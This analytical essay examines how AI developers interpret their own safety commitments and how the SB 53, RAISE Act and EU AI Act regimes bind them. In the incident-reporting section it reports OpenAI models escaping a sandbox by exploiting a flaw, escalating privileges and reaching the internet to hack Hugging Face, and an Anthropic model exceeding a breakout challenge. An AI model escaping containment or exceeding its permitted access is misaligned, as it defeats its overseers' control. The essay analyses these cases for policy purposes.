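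A similar argument began in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Google's promise to evaluate updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said that it had also run further evaluations and that these had confirmed the update was safe to launch.

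A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, its first answer depended on reading "performance" as the performance of the model, not of the product people were using. Its second answer is better, because if Google ran the extra tests, it kept its promise to evaluate, although outsiders couldn't see the results.

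OpenAI's dispute over the meaning of "frontier" began in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. OpenAI said that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, it published the current Preparedness Framework and promised in the announcement to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model if "frontier" means the most capable models, since its reasoning models were stronger. But the announcement's examples of frontier releases for which OpenAI had already published findings included GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, a small and inexpensive model. OpenAI had written in the first version of GPT-4.5's system card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line. So OpenAI used the word in at least two senses within two months. It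 later put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page. The Preparedness Framework gives examples of frontier models but no definition, and leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the definition in California law.

The clearest departure from a commitment was by xAI. In August 2025, it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. This added an exception to an unambiguous numerical limit, though it can be defended as an account of the limit's purpose, since people ask a coding model for programs more often than for facts. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's computer.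 A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, but one result just below the limit isn't evidence that xAI designed the model to pass.

### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

A developer that can amend its framework has less need to strain its interpretation of the wording. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and limits on misuse. Level 3, or ASL-3, required Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy so that this requirement no longer covered theft by certain insiders, including employees with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

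Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the exclusion might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. One could reply that stopping a trusted employee is much harder than keeping out criminals, and that a standard nobody can meet offers no protection. Both points may be right. The timing suggests that Anthropic compared its security with the promise shortly before it took effect, and changed the promise where the two didn't match. Anthropic listed the change in its public record of revisions, so readers could compare the versions. That is more open than reinterpreting the old wording, but the practical result is much the same.

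Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The policy had promised that if a model reached certain capabilities, Anthropic would put stated safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause if the company could not meet the required standard. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

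Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence because insiders rarely describe the pressure to read a rule narrowly. Vague wording contributed to that pressure, but so did the stakes. A slowdown would have been so expensive for Anthropic that every judgement about whether a model had crossed a threshold became a judgement about whether to stay in business as a leading developer. Karnofsky also said that Anthropic had not made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. This claim is harder to assess, since Karnofsky was defending the new policy and had reason to describe the old one as both dangerous and honestly applied.

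The change was still in place in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back" on pausing. The index also recommended replacing qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones linked to risk. Quantitative thresholds would leave fewer defensible readings, but they would not reduce what a developer loses by pausing, so the cause of the pressure that Karnofsky described would remain.

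### When developers resolved doubt in favour of more safeguards

Developers have also applied safeguards before they were sure their frameworks required them. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer rule this out, though it had not determined that the model could give such help.

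Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below that threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for writing that provision and for following it at a launch, but it was doing what it had already committed to do when in doubt, rather than choosing to do more than it had promised.

OpenAI had more freedom over GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework leaves the decision on a threshold to "holistic judgment" informed by tests. OpenAI regarded passing its three cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The tests had obvious weaknesses. For example, one covered only flaws in web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack. OpenAI could have cited these weaknesses and ordered more tests while treating the model as below High, but it applied the safeguards.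 In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated thresholds as crossed "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule this out, but this wording does not commit it to doing so again.

Among these examples, the developer gave up the most in the case of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

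Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The delays and the computing power used suggest that these measures were more than symbolic.

OpenAI read the trigger for Critical broadly but the consequence less strictly. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but let work that met the new controls continue. Taken literally, the clause allows this once the company has written down a suitable standard, even if it has not fully implemented it. The previous version was stricter. According to OpenAI's (2025) report on its voluntary commitments,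 only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards could continue in development, so the safeguards had to have already reduced the risk.

OpenAI made the Astra decision about two weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, and in the same month California's attorney general announced a formal investigation into that attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A second escape by a stronger model would have been disastrous for the company. In the expected-penalty model, both the sanction and the chance of detection had risen sharply. OpenAI's staff may also have become more worried about the danger, as the company said.

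### What the scorecards measure

Individual disputes show how a developer interprets a promise under pressure, but not how often developers keep their promises, which several groups have tried to measure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

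Eleven large technology companies are unlikely to leave their most valuable files open to theft. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. The commitment was also vague, since the companies promised to "invest" in security without saying how much. The low score could therefore mean that companies neglected a vague promise, or that they kept it but published nothing about it.

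Giving no marks to promises without public proof could distort a comparison between precise and vague promises. Suppose companies make ten precise and ten vague promises and keep eight of each, but outsiders can find proof for seven of the kept precise promises and only three of the kept vague ones. The companies would score 70% on precise promises and 30% on vague ones, although they kept the same number of each.

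At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The deadline makes this commitment easier to check. xAI published a draft that February consisting largely of placeholders, and according to Gallagher it did not produce a more complete version until August. The companies also promised to set thresholds for risks that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Compliance with this commitment is harder to check, because a company can meet it on paper with a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

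*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure what companies promised, not whether they complied.

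The Future of Life Institute's indices combine promises, disclosures and conduct, which a reader interested in compliance has to separate. In December 2025, its expert reviewers gave no company an overall grade above C+. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and OpenAI's strong external testing, but criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause. Anthropic's change did not break that commitment, whereas xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own published limit.

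None of these scores shows that companies keep vague promises less often. The xAI cases suggest that a company may break even a precise promise openly. It would be fairer to score each vague commitment twice, once on the narrowest defensible reading and once on the broadest. A company has kept its promise if it passes on both readings and broken it if it fails on both. Where the results differ, the score depends on who interprets the commitment. GPT-5.3-Codex would pass on the narrow reading if one accepts OpenAI's finding on autonomy. It would fail on the broad reading unless OpenAI has an internal Safeguards Report that it didn't mention. Scorers would also need access to at least a sample of internal evidence to find out how many promises companies keep without telling anyone.

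### When developers read narrowly

AI developers read their own safety commitments narrowly in some cases but not in others. When a commitment is unclear, they tend to read it as requiring safeguards they already have, but not safeguards that would cause delays.

| Decision | How the developer resolved the doubt | State of the safeguard at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No model card due for an experimental release | Card published about three weeks later |
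| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 applied | In place at launch, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | Treated as High | In place at launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, autonomy, February 2026 | No misalignment safeguards due | Monitoring not yet adequate |
| Astra, August 2026 | Treated as possibly Critical | Not ready; OpenAI paused work to build it |

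Astra is the exception, and it came just after an accident that had made inadequate safeguards look very risky. The other four decisions fit the view that companies exploit vagueness when compliance is burdensome, but they also fit a kinder explanation. A developer that expects a model to be dangerous prepares safeguards early, so they will be ready in the cases where it sincerely believes they are due. Google may have had no card ready because it honestly thought it didn't need one yet.

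The kinder explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had published the misalignment safeguard in April 2025 and could see that its models were getting better at cyber tasks and at working for long periods. It had ten months to build adequate internal monitoring, or at least a test for autonomy with a fixed threshold. By February it had neither, and without the test, the narrow reading was easier to defend. OpenAI need not have acted in bad faith, since a busy company can easily put off work that would add to its obligations.

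These five decisions are too few to show how often developers read their commitments narrowly or cautiously. They are also a poor sample, because watchdogs look for narrow readings and developers announce their cautious ones in blog posts. The sample leaves out ordinary decisions that nobody wanted to publicise, including those where staff quietly concluded that a model was below a threshold.

The most useful data would be a complete list of each developer's threshold decisions, including the uneventful ones. For every model, the list would record what staff were unsure about, how they resolved it, whether the safeguard was ready at the time and how long they expected it to delay the launch. If developers applied safeguards in, say, 80% of doubtful cases when the safeguards were ready but only 20% when they were not, vague thresholds would be helping them protect their schedules. A more innocent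 explanation would be plausible only if their earlier forecasts had also rated the models without ready safeguards as less dangerous. Similar rates in both groups would suggest that the publicly disputed cases are exceptions.

A few documents would be enough to settle the question for GPT-5.3-Codex. Drafts from April 2025 could show whether the authors meant the safeguard to depend on autonomy. Emails could show when someone at OpenAI first noticed the ambiguity, and whether the company was already using the model widely by then. It would also help to know whether anyone at OpenAI planned to have the misalignment safeguards ready for the first High cyber model. If a 2025 project plan lists them as required for launch, OpenAI's own staff once read the clause as the Midas Project does.

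## What changes when the law makes a developer's own wording binding

The Midas Project could only ask OpenAI what its drafters had meant, but a state attorney general can demand their drafts and emails. Legal force should therefore give a developer less room to interpret its own wording, because someone outside the company can check how it reached its reading and ask a court to reject it. Sceptics expect the opposite, because a developer can reduce its risk of being fined for breaking its promises by making vaguer ones. California, New York and the European Union have all attached legal duties to documents that developers write themselves, but they differ in how much they let the developer decide.

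### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers two groups of companies, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers need a safety framework. A new company that had raised $3 billion from investors but had little revenue would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model. It would not have to explain how it manages the model's risks.

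A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights. The statute does not set the level of the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards. A developer could set a single threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and still have described its approach.

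The developer may also change the framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the statute does not say which version applies in the meantime. A developer might amend a clause on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the amendment three weeks later. It could say it had followed the framework in force on Tuesday, but its website would still have shown the old clause that day, and the attorney general could call that misleading.

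Large developers help define when one of the law's requirements applies. Every developer must publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" model, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. Google argued that its updated Deep Think needed no new evaluation, and that argument would be easier to make under a definition Google had written.

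SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts a statement made in good faith only if the statement "was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere belief is not enough. Failing to follow one's own framework is a separate violation, and the statute provides no good-faith defence to it. If a court had decided that OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's honest belief that it had complied might have excused its saying so, but not the missing safeguard. For the missing safeguard, good faith could have affected only the size of the fine, which depends on how severe the violation was.

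It is uncertain how judges would read an unclear framework. The legislature told them to interpret SB 53 "liberally" to serve its purposes, but a framework is not part of the statute, so that instruction may not apply. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. If they treated frameworks the same way, vague wording would be riskier for developers. Judges are reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a duty it could not have identified in advance, but a company that wrote the duty itself has a weaker case for leniency.

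The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a safeguard that was missing for sixty days might be one violation or sixty. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would also have required annual outside audits, from 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, but the enacted law does not require them.

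SB 53 also does not give any agency a general power to write rules under it, or give developers a way to request an advisory opinion. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may adopt regulations only to let developers meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. This review may keep the compute threshold up to date, but it does not cover vague terms in the duties themselves.

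### How California has enforced the law

In February 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation concerned sexualised images made with the company's chatbot, not safety frameworks. By the end of September, Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

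The same week, the California Department of Justice announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face hack. The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California had sued OpenAI in November, so in early December the case was still too recent to have produced a judgment on what a framework requires.

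The state issued its subpoena and sued after a public hack, but it had not publicly resolved the February complaint about a disputed clause. This is unsurprising for a busy prosecutor, but it suggests that a narrow reading is still unlikely to lead to a penalty if it causes no accident.

OpenAI's legal exposure also extended beyond SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had already announced its own subpoena over the hack in August. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight laws for the most advanced AI, so Alabama is not among them. A state can evidently investigate a developer without such a law, though it then has to find a legal duty outside the developer's framework.

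### New York's law and the power to write rules

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

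New York's framework duty differs slightly from California's. In the text published by the New York State Legislature, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the two duties as using the same language. A company that writes "We rely on expert judgement to decide whether a model is dangerous" has described an approach, but has hardly described in detail how it handles thresholds. New York has made it harder to comply with empty wording, although "in detail" is itself vague.

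In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can clarify the law. It may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed" and may add reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could specify that a detailed threshold must name the tests the developer uses and the results that would trigger safeguards. Its power to order particular safeguards is less clear, because the law requires developers to describe and follow their own. Governor Hochul has said that the state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but that might take a new law.

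The office made that first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Large developers must pay the office's costs, so its budget need not depend entirely on the legislature. But the companies it supervises can offer experts salaries that a state agency would struggle to match, and in its first year the office may rely heavily on their explanations of their own frameworks.

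### The European route

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are standards, and a provider cannot weaken them by promising less.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in a process run by the European Commission, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework and defines "systemic risk tiers" in measurable terms, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The developer explains how it will decide whether a risk is "acceptable" and promises to continue only if the risk is acceptable. It must give the framework and a safety report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that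 supervises these models.

The developer therefore still decides what "acceptable" means, but the AI Office can object to a bad choice because the Act itself imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk. California's attorney general has no equivalent argument under SB 53. If a developer's framework allows a serious risk, and the developer follows the framework and describes it honestly, the state has little to enforce.

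Signing the Code is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing gives a developer more certainty, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance and doesn't protect the developer completely.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which models and companies the duties cover, and its FAQs address questions such as what signing involves. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the FAQs, the Commission said that during the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That gave developers an official answer about how strictly they had to read their promises, but only until August 2026.

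The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

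The Commission has much greater powers than either state. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer deciding whether to delay a launch could ignore California's fine but would have to take one of that size into account.

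### Who has interpreted "critical safety incident"

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The legislature defined four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
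- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind doesn't count if it happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

Before the law passed, the legislature narrowed the term by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack, because it had caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

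The first reason rules out the first three kinds of incident but not the fourth, which doesn't require an injury. The second reason is doubtful because OpenAI designed its test, and turned off the models' safety filters, to measure how well they could hack, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI and escape. The exclusion fits another case in KQED's article much better. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Even there, the model went further than the challenge required and found its own way to the wider internet, which the researcher may not have been trying to elicit.

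The better argument for OpenAI was that breaking in is not deception. Its models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, gained greater privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. A court might call this deception if the models disguised their activity as ordinary requests, but the narrow reading is stronger if they only exploited the flaw. OpenAI was the first to have the logs needed to tell which happened.

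OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but that does not show whether it filed a report under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services could have given the term an official meaning when it reviewed a report, but the law keeps those reports out of public records. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The summary may show which borderline incidents developers reported, but not the ones they decided were outside the definition. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face does not have to wait for the developer to interpret the definition.

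New York uses the same four categories but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting at the latest when they learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. This makes it harder to postpone reporting by continuing to investigate, but leaves open what counts as deception. The EU's Code covers cases like the Hugging Face hack more directly. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm it causes, but the Code also includes serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, such as cyberattacks, and gives signatories five days to report them. A developer could still dispute whether a breach was "serious", but could hardly deny that the Hugging Face hack was a cyberattack.

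### The incentive to promise less

A developer might prefer a vague framework because it lowers the fines the developer can expect. A company that makes 40 specific promises about every release and releases five models a year would break about two promises a year, even if its staff kept each one 99% of the time. In California, that could cost it up to $2 million a year. If its lawyers replaced 30 of the promises with a single commitment to take "appropriate" measures, the company would clearly violate one of the remaining ten about once every two years. Its expected maximum fine would fall by about $1.5 million a year, even if its testing did not change.

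That saving is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and it wouldn't pay for much extra safety work. Low fines therefore give companies less reason to write vague promises and less reason to keep precise ones. A lawsuit can harm a company far more than the fine, because the company may have to disclose embarrassing emails and reassure large customers. Precise promises make a lawsuit easier to bring, so a cautious lawyer might still want to remove them.

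The best evidence that this happens is that two leading developers have separated their legal frameworks from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is less specific about safeguards than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. We would expect this separation if lawyers wanted the company's more demanding promises to have less legal force. It could also be a sensible way to let safety staff try new methods without making each one a legal duty.

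Separating the documents may not protect the developer completely. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI has to comply with both documents. OpenAI could reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has designated one. Even if OpenAI won, a false claim that it followed the voluntary document could still be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could then use the good-faith exception, which does not excuse a failure to follow the legal framework. A developer that moves a promise into a voluntary document may therefore no longer be legally required to keep it, only to avoid misleading people about whether it has.

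Developers have also weakened some of their most important promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain danger points, KQED reported. The new laws may have contributed, but Anthropic blamed competition. That is plausible because pausing would cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine.

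Promises that take little effort to keep, such as publishing test results within 30 days, would be better evidence. Competition gives a developer no strong reason to drop such a promise, but a busy team can easily miss the deadline. If developers mainly removed promises like this after the laws passed, fear of liability would be the likely cause. A researcher could give clauses from older and newer frameworks to people who didn't know their dates, and ask whether an outsider could tell if the company had broken each one. The researcher should do the same for developers too small to need a framework under the laws. If only the large developers' clauses had become vaguer, the laws would be a more convincing explanation than a general change in the industry.

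The laws could also improve the average framework while making the best ones less specific. A company with a detailed framework has promises it can remove, but one that had published nothing useful now has to address all ten subjects. Under SB 53, a draft full of placeholders, like xAI's first one, would probably count as a failure to publish a compliant document.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California has yet to make in implementing its law. With no agency to make rules, the attorney general would probably have to make that choice by deciding which vague frameworks to challenge. Until a court upholds such a challenge, a developer has little reason to write a more detailed framework than its competitors do.

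### Models used only inside the company

Developers have not released some of the most capable models. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that only uses a model itself does not have to publish a transparency report on it. But the developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight, and must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. The developer must then follow that framework. The law therefore applied to OpenAI's unreleased Astra, although the public had no right to a report on it.

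Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, so this wording could give developers a reason to assess less. Developers must follow their own frameworks, which limits this, but they decide in those frameworks when to assess internal use. The summaries are confidential. According to the legislature's analysis, late amendments removed assessments of internal models from what developers had to publish.

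New York's requirements are similar, but a developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the office's agreement. Without this requirement, a developer could call a yearly report "reasonable", and that reading would stand until someone sued. The office could also use its rule-making power to define when internal use is extensive.

The AI Act is weaker on models that never leave the company. Its duties generally depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes one used for research or development before release. According to its introductory text, the duties also should not apply to purely internal uses that are not "essential" to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes code for its public chatbot could argue that the model is not essential because its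 engineers could have done the work without it. The Code partly fills this gap for models on their way to market, because signatories promise to assess risks during development as well as at release. A model that the company keeps for its own research could remain outside the European rules even if it is more dangerous than anything the company sells.

### What carries over from export controls

| | US export controls | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
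|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed text | BIS | The developer | The developer; the state office may add rules | The legislature and the Code's drafters, then the developer |
| Official answer before acting | Advisory opinion | No procedure | Possibly through rules | Guidelines, FAQs and informal contact with the AI Office |
| Maximum civil penalty | $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
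| Outside checks | BIS can require audits in a settlement | Developer describes its own use of outside assessors | Developer describes its own use of outside assessors | AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Licence | Often available for a particular export | None | None, but large developers must register | None, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |

The lesson about penalties applies most directly. BIS can base a fine on the value of an illegal sale, so a company that gains more from a narrow reading of the rules also risks more. California's SB 53 has the same maximum fine whether a broken promise sped up the release of a minor update or of the company's most valuable model. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which equals the maximum fine for 300 violations of SB 53. The EU's maximum does rise with the size of the company, but not with what it gained from the violation.

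The three hard-drive makers all faced the same export rule, so Seagate could see that Western Digital and Toshiba read it more cautiously, and BIS later cited such caution against Seagate. Each AI developer, by contrast, has its own framework, so if Anthropic applies a safeguard that OpenAI does not, OpenAI can answer that it never made the same promise. For the same reason, a court ruling on one developer's clause will help other developers less than a ruling on an export regulation helps other exporters, unless the ruling interprets words from the statute itself.

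Seagate's narrow reading was weak because BIS had answered the question in the official explanation published with the rule. A developer writes any explanation of its own framework. If it says nothing in advance, it can choose an explanation later and avoid giving the attorney general one to use against it. To get the benefit of BIS's practice, a state would need to make developers explain their terms when they publish them, or let an agency explain those terms.

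Official answers would help, but the cloud-computing opinions show that a company can influence an answer by how it describes its technology. This danger is greater with AI models, because the developer may be the only organisation that has tested the model. An agency that could test the model itself, as the AI Office can, would not need to rely as much on the developer's account.

The licence option is the part of the export-control comparison that applies least well to AI developers. An exporter that cannot tell whether a rule covers a sale can apply for a licence, as SK Hynix did, instead of having to defend its own interpretation. A developer in California has no similar option. It can release the model based on the interpretation it prefers, or delay the release without knowing whether anyone would have objected. Caution therefore disadvantages an exporter less, because it may still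 get to make the sale, whereas a cautious developer may fall behind its competitors.

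## Drafting and guidance practices that leave less room

A developer that cannot apply for a licence or an official answer has to act on its own interpretation of the rules. Whoever writes those rules can leave less to interpret, or have someone else interpret them before the company has a product to sell. Accountants and tax officials have tried most of the methods for doing this, so the best evidence on their effects and drawbacks comes from those fields.

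### Defined triggers

The most obvious method is to define the trigger. A framework that requires safeguards for "large-scale" internal use could instead require them once 100 employees use a model in the same week. Outsiders would then have only one fact to check, but the company could also avoid the safeguards by limiting use to 99 employees a week.

The survey in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) shows both effects. In it, 253 auditors from one large firm described 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings, which means choosing accounting that moves reported profit in the direction managers want. The auditors also said whether they had made the client correct its accounts. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) separates the attempts by whether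 the accounting standard was precise and whether the client had structured the transaction, for example by changing the terms or timing of a contract. The table gives the share of attempts that auditors made clients correct.

| Accounting standard | Structured | Not structured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 7 of 46 (15%) | 97 of 156 (62%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |
| Imprecise | 7 of 21 (33%) | 115 of 292 (39%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |

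A precise standard helped the auditor when the client had made an aggressive claim, often because the client seemed not to know the rule, but it helped the client when the client had structured the transaction to satisfy the rule. Precise standards did better overall because only 23% of the attempts under them were structured. If the rates for structured and unstructured attempts stayed the same, precise standards would lose their advantage once that share reached about half. The share may well be higher among makers of advanced chips, since Nvidia redesigned its products after both sets of export limits. The survey also relies on auditors' memories of attempts they noticed, and a well-structured transaction is easy to miss.

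*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) found, in experiments about leases, that more precise standards led finance executives to report more aggressively. A company that leases a lorry for most of its useful life has more or less bought it on credit, and accounting standards at the time required the company to show such a "capital" lease as a debt. An "operating" lease stayed off the balance sheet, so the company looked less indebted. The American standard required capital treatment if the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life, while the international one said "the major part" of it.

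The researchers gave executives one of these tests and a lease that could plausibly be kept on or off the balance sheet. Of the 49 who used the 75% test, 61% kept the lease off the balance sheet, compared with 15% of the 47 who used "the major part". Executives who used "the major part" worried more that regulators would second-guess them, and thought more about the economic substance of the lease. A strong audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) made executives more careful only under the 75% test.

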